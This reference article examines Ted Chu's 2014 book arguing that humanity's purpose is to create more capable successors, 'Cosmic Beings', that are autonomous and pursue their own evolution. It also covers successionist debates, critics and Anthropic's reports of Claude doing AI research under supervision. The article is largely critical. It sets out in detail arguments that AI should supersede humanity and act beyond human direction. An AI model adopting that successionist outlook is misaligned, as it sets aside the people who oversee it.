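# Ted Chu's case for Cosmic Beings as humanity's successors

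## Ted Chu and the 2014 book

Ted Chu is a business economist who grew up in China and made his career in the United States and Abu Dhabi. His *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) is a long philosophical book about what humanity is for. Chu argues that human beings are a means as well as an end. In his view, evolution has brought them to the point where they can deliberately create successors more capable than themselves, and their purpose is to do so. He calls these successors Cosmic Beings, or CoBe, and they might be artificial intelligences, cyborgs or genetically altered humans. He considers human happiness worth pursuing, but secondary to creating them.

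The book belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, Gouw, Green and Peters (2022) describe it as a global movement for radical human enhancement. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is no longer human in its basic capacities. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner places the transhuman in between, with abilities beyond the human range but still on the way to the posthuman. He illustrates the movement's usual hope with an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". Chu, by contrast, cares less about becoming posthuman than about bringing posthumans into existence. His cosmic setting is less unusual. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, other transhumanists also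 regard machine intelligence as part of a larger unfolding of intelligence in the universe.

In the current debate about AI, alignment is the aim of making AI systems act on the intentions, interests or values of humans. Successionism is the view that AI or other posthuman beings should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans do not survive. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to align it with human values. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, argues that the label obscures a second group, who also want posthumans to take over from the biological species but want them to be transformed versions of existing people. Many in that group reject AI successionism.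 Chu's definition of a Cosmic Being is loose enough to include both kinds of successor, so the label fits him only roughly.

### Career

Chu earned a degree in economic management from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1986 and a doctorate in economics from Georgetown University in 1991. He was a staff consultant at Arthur D. Little from 1988 to 1992. These dates come from the speaker's biography for his talk *China in the Global Economy* (Chu, 2010). His thesis dealt with the production efficiency frontier, the most that a producer can get out of a given set of inputs. The biographical note published with the podcast interview *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2014) presents the thesis as an early sign of his interest in advanced technology, though that may be a generous reading of an economics dissertation.

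He then spent two years at Decision Focus, a management science consultancy in Silicon Valley, and about a year as a macroeconomist at the World Bank. In 1996 he joined General Motors, where his posts included senior economist for the Asia Pacific region.

Chu's title at General Motors is usually given wrongly. He has described himself as "a chief economist" for the company, and publicity for the book repeats the claim. But the slides for his June 2009 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Economic and Auto Industry Outlook* (2009), list him as "Lead Economist and Director of Global Industry Analysis". A China Daily reporter had used nearly the same title a week earlier, and the 2010 biography has "senior manager". G. Mustafa Mohatarem was the company's chief economist throughout. KEI's *G. Mustafa Mohatarem*, a biography from the Korea Economic Institute, dates his tenure from 1995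 to 2018, and he was still using the title in *Peak or Plateau* (Mohatarem, 2016), two years after Chu's book came out.

"Lead economist" is therefore the safer description. The grander title predates the book's marketing, since it already appears in *ADIA looks to GM for economist*, a trade-press report of Chu's next appointment. According to the same report, he had been at General Motors only "since 2006", perhaps the year he took up his last post there. The 2010 biography clearly states that he joined in 1996.

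Chu next joined the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, apparently in 2010. The title "chief economist" is correct for this job, and Reuters used it when reporting the hiring. Reuters also cited analysts who estimated the fund's assets at $500 billion to $700 billion. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose *Book review* (2014) is the main scholarly response to the book, mistakenly called Chu the "former head of investments for Abu Dhabi". Chu's job was to produce economic analyses and recommendations in a strategy unit under Jean-Paul Villain.

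By March 2014 Chu had left the fund and was a clinical professor of economics at New York University Abu Dhabi. His research there covered globalization and what he called "posthuman economics". He was also a senior scholar at ChangCe, an independent think tank in Beijing.

Chu's job titles have affected how people have sold and received the book, though they don't affect its argument. Zimmerman, for example, thought that Chu's standing in business might win transhumanism a hearing in industry and finance, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had in Silicon Valley.

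### How the book came about

Chu came from a poor family, and at 29 he went through what Danaylov calls an existential midlife crisis. He then searched for the meaning of life and eventually wrote a book manuscript. He survived the attacks of 11 September 2001 but lost the manuscript in them.

By 2014 Chu had spent about 15 years researching humanity's place in the universe independently, alongside his paid work, reading in evolutionary theory, history, politics, philosophy and religion. He also founded the CoBe Institute, a Michigan nonprofit named after the Cosmic Being. There is little public record of the institute beyond a line in biographies such as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Ted Chu*.

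The interest occasionally surfaced in his day job. In May 2009, with General Motors days from bankruptcy, he talked to China Daily about the future of the American car market, mostly about petrol prices, driving licences and scrappage rates. *It's Not a Deadend for the American Automobile Market* (Cai, 2009) reports that Chu ended by arguing that Americans should stop trying to win back their central place in manufacturing, and that the country's next leap would come from biology and artificial intelligence. In the Chinese text he goes further and calls American manufacturing a sunset industry. The following week, on his closing slide for an automotive audience in Chicago, he promised "no sunset" for the car business and then asked whether America would "stand on the next frontier".

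### The book

Origin Press published Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* on 1 March 2014. The print edition has 525 pages and the e-book 486. The publisher's outline, reproduced on a bookseller's page, begins with a survey of Eastern and Western thought about human purpose, then traces evolution up to the present and turns to what science may soon make possible.

Zimmerman finds three themes in the book: evolution, religion and the philosophy of Friedrich Nietzsche. Chu takes from Nietzsche the idea that humanity needs a goal beyond itself now that belief in God has weakened. The longest chapter is about perspectives, the large frameworks within which people set their goals, and why anyone should adopt one that would justify the effort and risk of creating Cosmic Beings. Chu also replies to objections in a long section.

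Chu spends much less time on engineering. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, in a review republished by IEET (2014), noted that Chu assumes posthuman beings are technically feasible and goes into little detail about current work in AI, robotics or synthetic biology. Chu's subject is the culture, politics and religion of the transition. He opens the book by asking what it would take for humanity to accept a new understanding of its place and purpose. He quotes the *Tao Te Ching*, the Gospels, Mao Zedong and Ronald Reagan because he wants to persuade readers of very different convictions that their own values already point towards his conclusion.

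### Reception

The book won the gold award for philosophy and an honourable mention in science in the 2014 INDIES, a prize for books from independent presses, according to Foreword Reviews' *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*. Most reviews were favourable. Zimmerman thought it might be the most important book in favour of transhumanism since Kurzweil's. Danaylov found it "absolutely profound", though not an easy or quick read. Prisco's review was the 24th most viewed of more than 1,000 articles published that year by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism.

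This praise came from a small circle. IEET also publishes the journal in which Zimmerman's review appeared, and IEET's executive director, James Hughes, had endorsed the book in the publisher's description, *About the Book* (2014). Six months before Zimmerman's review, 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014) quoted him calling the book the finest in its field since *The Singularity Is Near*. The praise may be right, but it is weak evidence of how philosophers or AI researchers who did not already share the book's outlook would receive it.

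The sympathetic reviewers had reservations. Prisco doubted that Chu's impersonal, almost deist substitute for religion would satisfy most people emotionally, and thought Chu had seen this problem without solving it. He also disliked the sharp line between humanity and its successors. He would prefer humans and machines to merge until nobody could tell them apart, in which case the posthumans "will be ourselves". This disagreement is substantial because it bears on whether Chu is proposing that humanity develop into its successors or be replaced by them.

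Zimmerman expected close readers of Nietzsche to complain that Chu relies too heavily on the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where humankind is something to be overcome, even though Zarathustra changes his account later in the book. He also expected some readers to dismiss Chu's project because artificial intelligence was barely possible. He allowed about 25 years for that question to become clearer, but it took less than half that time, and the objection now looks weaker.

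A reviewer from outside the movement was more puzzled. San Francisco Book Review's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) gave the book four stars out of five. The reviewer remarked that Chu does not explain in detail how the change would happen and that the book is hard to categorize, and thought Cosmic Beings would probably result from selective human breeding. In 2014, Chu himself listed the means as robotics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. If an attentive reader can finish the 525-page book with the impression that he meant breeding, Chu has probably left the mechanism too vague.

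The book has received little attention since. The Christian Transhumanist Association includes it on its reading list, as an account of humanity as "the self-transcendent species". There is little sign that it has had the impact on industry and finance that Zimmerman hoped for.

### Talks and interviews

In his known public appearances, Chu spoke as an industry economist until 2010 and about the book in the spring of 2014.

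| Date | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2009 | China Daily article by Cai | The American car market, with closing remarks on biology and AI |
| 5 June 2009 | Automotive Outlook Symposium, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | The recession and car sales |
| 12 May 2010 | Presentation, "China in the Global Economy" | China's previous ten years and the next ten |
| 19 March 2014 | Singularity Weblog, 70-minute interview with Danaylov | Chu's life, the book, religion, the Singularity, unemployment |
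| Reported 15 April 2014 | Talk to a small group, in three videos on Chu's YouTube channel | The book, and the "Third Wave" |

The Singularity Weblog interview is the fullest of these on Chu's ideas. Some forecasters expect a "Singularity", a moment when technological progress becomes so fast that it transforms civilization almost at once. Chu considered this too simple and too easy, because nothing in evolutionary history had gone so smoothly. He expected difficulties and bottlenecks, and described one in economic terms: "Human beings are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth." He told Danaylov that humanity was still at the hunter-gatherer stage in developing human beings, because nobody knew how to produce better ones, though he thought that was about to change.

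In the April talk, Chu expanded the same thought into a theory of history. The futurist Alvin Toffler had divided the past into three successive waves of agriculture, industry and information technology. According to 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014), Chu rejected the third on economic grounds. He argued that computers had not changed the economic indicators as farming and factories had, and had only prolonged the industrial revolution by a few decades. He said the real third wave would be posthuman. His evidence was economic data from before 2014, so it is of little use for judging the effects of later AI.

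Searches in English and Chinese turn up no talk, article or post by Chu on these subjects after 2014, though he may have written or spoken about them since without leaving an easily found record. His known case for Cosmic Beings is the one he made in spring 2014, and he has no known public position on the AI systems built since.

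## What a Cosmic Being is and how it would come about

### The definition

Chu calls the Cosmic Being "the last great invention that humans will ever need to make". In a passage that Prisco quotes in his review for IEET, Chu defines it as an autonomous, intelligent being that is "spontaneously adaptive" and has a will to keep evolving and to push evolution's frontier forward in the universe.

As Zimmerman reads Chu, Cosmic Beings vastly surpass humans in intelligence and in many other ways. Chu's definition also calls them "autonomous" without explaining the word, which most naturally means that they pursue their own aims without waiting for human instructions.

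"Spontaneously adaptive" presumably means that the being changes to suit new conditions without anyone redesigning it. Chu explained why this matters to him in an email interview for a Brazilian university magazine (Junges and Gallas, 2014, *A fabricação de uma nova humanidade*). Natural evolution fitted humans to Earth, not to the extreme conditions elsewhere. People have reached the Moon, but cost and the limits of the human body and mind keep them from spreading much further. Chu therefore wants beings that would feel at home throughout the universe. He expects them to need enormous amounts of energy and to find ways to use most, if not all, of the Sun's output.

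The will to keep evolving is the most unusual condition because it is a motive, not an ability. A machine that solved every problem people gave it and was then content to stop would not be a Cosmic Being, however intelligent.

The definition does not mention consciousness. Chu lists conscious robots among the possible successors, and Prisco describes the successors as "hyper-aware", but neither settles whether an unconscious machine that met all the other conditions would count. The definition also does not require any resemblance to humans.

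In the interview with Junges and Gallas, Chu does not choose among his three routes: improved genomes, conscious robots, and cyborgs that combine human strengths with manufactured hardware and software. He expects posthuman development to resemble natural evolution, which produced many kinds of body before more sophisticated species appeared.

The genetic route fits the definition least well. According to Zimmerman, Chu thinks Cosmic Beings will escape the limits of the organic body, which is fragile and gives rise to craving and aggression. A human with an improved genome still has an organic body, so this route looks more like an early step than the final one. In the talk that 33rd Square reported in April 2014, Chu told listeners they could call the new species "transhumans or cyborgs" if they liked, though he preferred CoBe.

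### Four test cases

The cases in this table are illustrations made for this reference. Neither the cases nor the verdicts are Chu's.

| Case | Autonomous and intelligent? | Adapts by itself? | Has a will to keep evolving? | Advances evolution in the universe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gene-edited human | Yes, as other people are | Only as other people do | Not necessarily | No |
| A 2026 AI model doing research under supervision | Intelligent, but only partly autonomous | No, people decide when to retrain it | Unknown | Not directly |
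| A probe that copies itself unchanged | Autonomous, perhaps not intelligent | No | No | It spreads without developing |
| A cyborg that rewrites its own aims | Yes | Yes | Only while it keeps that aim | Depends on its aims |

The first three fall short. The gene-edited human has taken one of Chu's routes but may have no interest in evolution. The AI model may do difficult intellectual work, but people choose its task and decide what becomes of it. The probe could travel further than any human and still fall short, because Chu wants life and mind to develop as they spread. A real probe would make copying errors, and a large population of such probes might begin to evolve, but blindly, as bacteria do.

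The cyborg reveals a conflict in the definition of a Cosmic Being, which requires both full autonomy and a will to keep evolving. A fully autonomous being can revise any of its aims, including that will, but if it gives up the will, it stops being a Cosmic Being. Its makers could fix the will permanently, but then it would not be free to change the aim Chu cares about most. The known accounts of his argument do not resolve this conflict.

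### Prisco's "Cosmic Humans"

The gene-edited human and the cyborg also show how gradual the change from human to posthuman could be, which supports Prisco's complaint that Chu separates the two too sharply. Prisco would prefer a merger in which people improve themselves with synthetic biology and AI, while artificial life takes in "mind grafts" from humans who have uploaded their minds to computers. He calls the result "Cosmic Humans" and thinks the idea fits Chu's outlook equally well and has more emotional appeal. He argues that people need not fear a posthuman takeover, because children keep their identity when they grow up.

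The comparison with children fits someone who changes gradually and keeps their memories much better than it fits a robot built from scratch, which was never a human child. Prisco's picture also leaves out people who decline to merge, who could still face a takeover by those who accept.

Chu's later remarks come closer to Prisco's position than the language of his book does. In July 2014, five months after the review first appeared, he told Junges and Gallas that the posthuman future was about advancing human beings, not leaving them behind, and he spoke of freeing people from genetic slavery. But he kept conscious robots on his list and did not require continuity with existing people. Prisco's alternative would therefore narrow Chu's proposal considerably.

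Prisco's preference remains common. Torres distinguishes AI successionists from people who hope that an AI aligned with their wishes and far beyond human ability will let them merge with machines and upload their minds.

### Conscious evolution

Chu places all these routes in a three-stage history of evolution. The first stage is natural evolution, which has run undirected for more than 3 billion years. The second and third are phases of conscious evolution, which minds direct.

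Phase 1.0 is human culture. In the interview with Junges and Gallas, Chu says it began with the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, which he puts at 150,000 years ago. Culture is far more flexible and powerful than natural evolution, as the pace of change over the last 10,000 years shows, but human nature stays fixed throughout this phase. Phase 2.0 changes human nature or creates minds that do not share it. In 2014 Chu thought this phase had not begun but would soon. Prisco reports that Chu compares the present moment to a killer whale, at the top of its own habitat, leaping out of the water and glimpsing a more challenging world.

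Chu thinks people should pursue "conscious" evolution by letting new forms of life and intelligence emerge through variation and selection, as in nature, but much faster and with greater efficiency and variety. They would produce many different forms, see which ones cope with their surroundings, discard the failures and develop the rest, rather than have engineers design the successor, check the design and build it. He describes natural selection as "exuberant creation and ruthless elimination" and thinks the best science and culture also work by finding and discarding what fails.

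He calls this attitude "extreme nature-worshipping", though he reveres the process that produced living things rather than wilderness. For him the real significance of Darwin's theory is that humans can continue to evolve, so making artificial successors is a way of honouring nature. People still consciously decide to begin and set the pace and the range of variation, but they don't settle the result in advance.

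This approach is attractive because nobody can specify a body and mind for every environment in the universe, and a process that keeps adjusting does not need such a specification. It also partly answers the problem of the cyborg, since beings that stopped evolving might lose ground to those that continued.

But selection favours whatever survives and multiplies in a given environment, and that need not be intelligent, let alone have a will to extend the frontier, as bacteria show. To get Cosmic Beings reliably, people would have to choose the conditions of selection to produce them, which would bring back much of the design Chu wanted to avoid. "Ruthless elimination" is also harder to accept when the failed experiments may be conscious.

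Chu warns, in a passage Prisco quotes, that conscious evolution will have unpredictable consequences, "including calamities as well as magnificent, seemingly 'miraculous' advances". He thinks it has to follow nature's strategy, "only with more intensity". In Zimmerman's reading, the upheaval might exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Because the upheaval comes from the method itself, better planning could reduce it only so far.

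### The economist's argument

Chu also has an economic case for thinking that phase 2.0 is due. It draws on the interview with Junges and Gallas and the talk that 33rd Square reported, and it runs as follows:

1. Before industry, humanity lived in what economists call the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus. Population could grow exponentially but food production only linearly, so war, famine and disease kept numbers down.
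2. Industrial technology removed that limit. Only then did people recognize how much the agricultural age had constrained them.
3. The industrial age has a limit too, which computers postponed without beginning a new era.
4. Human beings are now the limit. They have largely exhausted their potential for growth and have become a bottleneck, the narrow point that holds back everything else. This also makes it harder to deal with ageing populations and environmental damage.
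5. The real third wave, after farming and industry, must therefore come from posthuman beings.

Many people disagreed with the fourth step and told Chu that human creativity has no limit and that growth still depends entirely on people, with intelligent machines as their servants. He replied that this only appeared to be true, because people see the limits of an old solution once a radically new one exists.

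That reply is true of some past inventions, but it would support almost any prediction of a hidden limit, including false ones. The comparison with farming is also weak because industry overcame the Malthusian trap by giving humans better tools and more energy, without replacing them with another species. The history Chu cites is therefore compatible with a third wave in which humans stay as they are and their machines improve.

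In the April talk he added a reason for urgency. Few people had any incentive to look for a new goal for humanity while the world economy was doing well, he said, but now growth was weaker and technology was making people obsolete. Unless people began work on their successors, more efficient machines would gradually reduce their role in the economy. Yet successors who outperform humans would presumably make unaltered humans obsolete sooner. The warning makes better sense if people become the new beings themselves, as Prisco wants.

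In his "posthuman economics", Chu sketches what would follow. He told Junges and Gallas that today's economy consists of very similar agents, human beings, whose tastes are easy to predict. Nearly everyone likes meat and would enjoy a house by the sea in a warm climate, so meat consumption rises with income and houses with a sea view cost more. A posthuman society would contain enhanced humans, robots and cyborgs, with a range of needs and desires that nobody can now imagine.

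Chu's main example is farmland. He bets that most new intelligent beings will have no taste or need for meat, so demand for livestock would fall or disappear and people could return the land to nature. He still expects the new beings to live richer lives because of greater productive capacity, with a sea view if they want one and pleasures that humans cannot imagine.

Chu's example is reasonable as supply and demand, but it covers only falling demand. In the same interview, he predicts beings who use most of the Sun's energy. Whether Earth's former pastures stayed wild would depend on where those beings lived and how they collected that energy, which the example does not address.

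Chu also suggests that enhanced humans or self-aware robots could have stronger altruistic motives than people do. A market economy could then work with looser rules, because fewer members would exploit the others. He concedes that the risks would grow as development sped up. But it is hard to see why rapid selection with ruthless elimination would produce altruists unless somebody deliberately selected for altruism.

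### Feasibility

Chu is confident that Cosmic Beings are technically possible because of what evolution has already done. Prisco quotes him as reasoning that if mindless evolution could produce conscious minds and "Einstein-like geniuses", AI can accomplish at least as much. Likewise, if something as intricate as the living cell came into existence, a nanotechnology laboratory should be able to match it.

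This is a good argument that physical processes can produce minds, but it doesn't establish that people will find a way to do the same, or how long they would need. Its most advanced example is Einstein. Evolution has not yet produced a being that can adapt to any environment in the universe, so evolution's record cannot show that such a being is possible.

Chu's confidence varied. According to 33rd Square's account of the April talk, he said that people already knew how to create their successors. The passage the publisher chose for *About the Book* is more cautious, describing freedom from humanity's genetic condition as within sight, "if not yet within our reach". Zimmerman reports that Chu also conceded that humanity might make Cosmic Beings a major goal and still fail. Chu therefore refused to call them a preordained destiny, and he noted that totalitarian movements had used talk of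 destiny to justify terrible deeds.

Zimmerman's estimate that a clearer answer would take about 25 years concerned artificial intelligence, which is only part of what Chu needs. The most relevant evidence since then is how much AI systems contribute to building other AI systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs. According to the company's own figures, reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, and it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

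These numbers are approximate, since Claude also rated the tasks. Outsiders can check only part of such evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a better idea of what the models can do. In April 2026 the company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not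 carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

This is strong evidence for the "intelligent" part of Chu's definition, at least in research, and for some of the autonomy. Human review is also a concrete example for his bottleneck argument, because Anthropic expects it to hold back AI development if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic says researchers ordinarily make progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which resembles the trial and error that Chu recommended. But people still decide what counts as broken, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without them.

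The rest of the definition is untested. When Claude improves an AI system, it is doing a task that people set, which reveals little about whether it has a will to evolve. It also does not adapt spontaneously in Chu's sense, because Anthropic decides when to train a new version and what to train it for. Success at research on Earth does not show that an artificial mind could maintain itself and keep developing in the extreme conditions that led Chu to look beyond humans.

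## Why Chu ranks cosmic evolution above human happiness

Even if people could build Cosmic Beings, they would need a reason to do it. Chu gave a compact one in his July 2014 interview with Junges and Gallas. He starts from a picture of the universe as a vast, dark, cold place with a few clusters of hot spots, where life and intelligence are known to have appeared only once. The argument then runs as follows:

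1. Over more than 3 billion years, evolution has led from single-celled organisms to a civilization that sends spacecraft out of the solar system.
2. Humans are the only species on Earth aware of this.
3. If humanity has a purpose beyond its own existence, that purpose is to spread life and mind through the universe.
4. Natural evolution fitted humans to Earth, and they cannot do this as they are.
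5. Humanity should therefore create beings that can. Human happiness is good, but it is not the final aim.

The third premise is conditional, but Chu states the conclusion unconditionally. He concedes in the interview that people can debate whether humanity has any purpose beyond itself, but in his next answer he says that filling the universe with life and intelligence really is humanity's mission. His conclusion follows only if humanity does have such a purpose and that purpose gives people a duty strong enough to outrank their other aims.

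Others now express the third premise more casually. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Unlike Chu, who tries to argue for judging a species by what it starts, Musk gives no argument for this in his post.

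### Happiness and the "last man"

Chu considers the pursuit of happiness "appropriate and noble", according to the publisher's description, which the blogger Dunnemann reproduced. But 33rd Square quotes him as saying in his April 2014 talk, "What we should aim for is not happiness of humankind." He thinks people should instead justify human existence by working out their position and responsibilities in the universe.

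Zimmerman found it striking that an economist would rank cosmic evolution above human happiness. Economists commonly judge an economy by its utility to people, or roughly how well it satisfies their wants. Chu considers prosperity good in itself but values it mainly as a means. In his view, it contributes to the science that Cosmic Beings require, and humanity needs the same freedom and initiative that made billions of people richer to surpass itself.

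Chu thinks a culture devoted to maximizing utility has settled for the goals of the "last man", a figure in the prologue of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. Open Culture's *Is Modern Society Stealing What Makes Us Human?* (2019) describes the last man as someone who no longer creates, explores or takes risks. Once society meets everyone's needs, nobody suffers or has to strive against suffering, and everyone stagnates. In Nietzsche's story, the crowd hears the last man described and asks to become like him. If most people would make the same choice, Chu's programme would struggle to win majority support.

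This is a good criticism of comfort as life's only goal. Many people would think less of a life of pleasant idleness, even if the person living it had no complaints. But the criticism only supports having some demanding goal, and there are many such goals. Someone who spends forty years developing a vaccine or restoring a river is not a last man and doesn't need a posthuman successor. Utility in the economist's sense can also include such projects, since people want them.

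Chu also appeals to rewards for people. He told Junges and Gallas that the posthuman goal would be nobler and more gratifying than human happiness, and that the adventure would benefit everyone. If these benefits are part of the reason to adopt the goal, his argument for ranking cosmic evolution above happiness still depends partly on happiness in a broad sense.

### Nietzsche without the Earth

Nietzsche's alternative to the last man is the Overman, a higher type he offered as a goal to Europeans who had lost their belief in God. Chu offers Cosmic Beings (CoBe) for much the same reason, and Zimmerman suggests that the book could have been subtitled "Nietzsche 2.0". Zimmerman thinks Chu treats the Overman as an inspiration rather than a literal goal, because Chu writes far more often about CoBe.

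Chu's goal differs most from Nietzsche's in how it treats the body. Nietzsche assumed the Overman would transfigure the human body, and Zarathustra tells his listeners to remain "faithful to the Earth". Chu wants people to be faithful to cosmic creativity instead, and regards humanity as a temporary stage of it.

Zarathustra's line about the Earth comes from the same prologue that Chu relies on, and it accompanies a warning against people who preach hopes beyond the Earth. Nietzsche meant heaven, so Chu could reply that other planets are as much a part of the natural world as this one. But Nietzsche also objected that such hopes lead people to despise their bodies, and Chu's low view of the organic body comes close to the attitude Nietzsche was attacking.

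Zimmerman complains that Chu leans too heavily on the prologue, but he does not spell out how Zarathustra's account of the Overman changes later. Readers of Nietzsche often point to eternal recurrence, the thought that one's life will repeat exactly, forever, and the challenge of wanting it to. Someone who could want that would no longer treat the present as a means to something better, which is how Chu asks humanity to treat it.

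Even Nietzsche's prologue allows a more modest reading. Kidd, in *Our Cosmic Potential*, quotes its description of man as a rope over an abyss, "a bridge and not a goal", and connects it with a humanity still in its infancy, warlike and short-sighted but full of potential. On that reading, the bridge could lead to wiser humans. Chu can depart from Nietzsche, but he then needs his own reason why pursuing a goal beyond comfort must also mean going beyond humanity.

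### The Cosmic View as a faith

Chu draws partly on religion to justify ranking cosmic evolution above human happiness. In his Cosmic View, which is part philosophy and part impersonal faith, he judges human aims by what they contribute to evolution in the universe. According to Zimmerman, Chu interprets God as a transcendent creative principle at work in cosmic evolution, whereas the Biblical tradition regards God as an eternal and unchanging Creator. If God made humans in the image of this creative principle, they honour God by being creators themselves, and one thing they can create is a mind without the limits of human genes. The publisher's description calls this purpose a "new divine covenant".

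Chu takes the yearning for transcendence from Christianity and the West, and uses it to challenge secular humanists who seem satisfied with humanity as it is. He takes realism about human limitations and resistance to change from Chinese thought, and thinks it should always temper that yearning.

He also draws on the idea of unity. He told Junges and Gallas that the oneness of the universe, the Earth and humanity is among the deepest things humans know. In his view, humanity's final aim is to be one with the universe, and people can achieve it by spreading life and intelligence. Chu describes this as taking down mental borders. People first come to see themselves as citizens of the world rather than of a nation. They then learn from Darwin's theory that all species are one family. Finally they become cosmic citizens, who no longer assume that naturally evolved life is the only kind that ought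 to exist.

The Cosmic View has no personal God who cares about anyone and no hope of an afterlife. Prisco's review for IEET quotes Chu's advice to overcome the fear of death by making one's interests "gradually wider and more impersonal" until one's life merges into the universal whole. The passage closely follows Bertrand Russell's essay "How to Grow Old". Russell was an agnostic who offered the advice without appealing to any cosmic purpose, so a person can find comfort in it without accepting the rest of Chu's faith.

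Above all, believers in Chu's faith need courage. Zimmerman says Chu calls on readers to do something extraordinary despite significant risks. Chu considers it natural to dread a step into the unknown, and he wants supporters to educate people against a culture that exploits this dread. The believer's role is heroic in an old sense, because it means accepting danger for a result that others may enjoy instead. Faith is supposed to give believers the stamina for this. "Like a powerfully drawn bow, faith stretches the soul," Chu writes, in a passage that Prisco quotes. Chu also says that "we badly need single-minded religious zealots, political fanatics, and scientific cranks", because they persist through repeated setbacks. He relies on an open society, with many competing experiments and no world government, to limit the damage they do.

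*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on more recent beliefs of this kind, suggests why such a faith might attract people. AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and an ideology can relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Chu presents it as desirable and heroic, but denies that it is inevitable. This explanation gives people a reason to be suspicious of their enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

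Prisco doubted that the Cosmic View would comfort enough people. Chu acknowledged that most Americans never adopted the deism of the country's founders, who believed in a creator that does not intervene. He proposed blending the cosmic God with "certain human-friendly characteristics", much as astronomers add colours to space telescope pictures to bring out detail and attract interest.

The comparison between giving the creative principle a caring face and colouring a telescope picture is weaker than it looks, because the colours usually represent real differences in the light. If the creative principle does not care about anyone, a caring face would represent nothing real, and believers who noticed might feel cheated. Prisco hopes that others will develop the Cosmic View into an emotionally satisfying "Religion 2.0".

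Chu told Junges and Gallas that the project needs everyone's participation and is more than a challenge for a technological elite. He would not get that participation if he settled for a faith that only an elite finds moving. Yet Zimmerman thinks he is in effect appealing to scientific, industrial and financial elites, since most people will not adopt transhumanism.

### From a trend to a purpose

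The first premise is true of the line of descent that led to humans, but evolution as a whole has no such clear direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so random variation had room to spread only towards greater complexity. A few lineages became very complex while most life remained bacterial. If Gould is right, the history that impresses Chu could have happened without any drive towards intelligence.

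The second premise is sound as far as anyone knows. Awareness matters because only a being that knows about a process can decide to continue it. But the same awareness lets people decide not to continue it.

The fourth is strong for long distances. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that humans cannot reach other galaxies as long as their bodies need oxygen, water and food, and that even a trip to Mars is difficult. The fourth is less clear for shorter distances. Chu hoped that people would reach Mars within a few decades, and humans in sealed habitats could carry life and mind some way into space without a successor.

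Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise and in the step from there to a duty. David Hume observed that writers on morals slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining the change. Evolution produced parasites as well as spacecraft, and nobody thinks people have a duty to spread parasites. Chu could say that the creative principle gives evolution its purpose, but an impersonal principle has no intentions. Even a real intention would not create a duty. Parents may have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, but the child still has no duty to become a farmer.

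Chu's own material contains a better argument. Zimmerman reports Chu's warning that a meteor could end self-conscious life on Earth, which would be a cosmic tragedy if such life is rare. If minds are valuable, people have some reason to protect them and perhaps to spread them, whether or not evolution has a purpose.

Chu still has to explain why a universe full of minds is better than an empty one. If he answers that those minds would enjoy their lives, then well-being is still the final aim, though no longer only human well-being. Many utilitarians could agree with that, and maximizing utility, which Chu associates with the last man, might even be a reason to create Cosmic Beings. If he answers that intelligence and growth are valuable whether or not anyone is better off for them, he keeps his ranking but has to defend a claim that many people would reject.

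Humanists object to the whole outlook. In a Vox article, Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism to oppose AI successionists. That same month, she interviewed the philosopher Shannon Vallor for Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026). Both were criticizing transhumanists or successionists in general. Samuel argues that contempt for humanity is too easy on people because it expects nothing of them. Vallor considers anti-humanism a symptom of loneliness, exhaustion and failing institutions, and says its supporters present it as a more enlightened frame of mind.

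Chu calls humanity "a noble product of the evolutionary process", in a passage that 33rd Square quotes, and he expects a great deal of it, so the charge of contempt does not fit him well. Vallor's account of the mood fits better, since Chu himself thought weaker growth and the fear of obsolescence had made people readier for a new goal. That explains when the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether the idea is right.

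Another of Vallor's points applies more directly to Chu's argument. Humanists wrongly imagined that other living things could not have feelings, intelligence or moral standing, and Vallor says that people who have corrected this error find it easy to go one step further. Chu does this when he moves from kinship with other species to cosmic citizenship. But kinship with animals, though a reason to care about creatures that already exist and can suffer, gives nobody a duty to create new kinds of creature.

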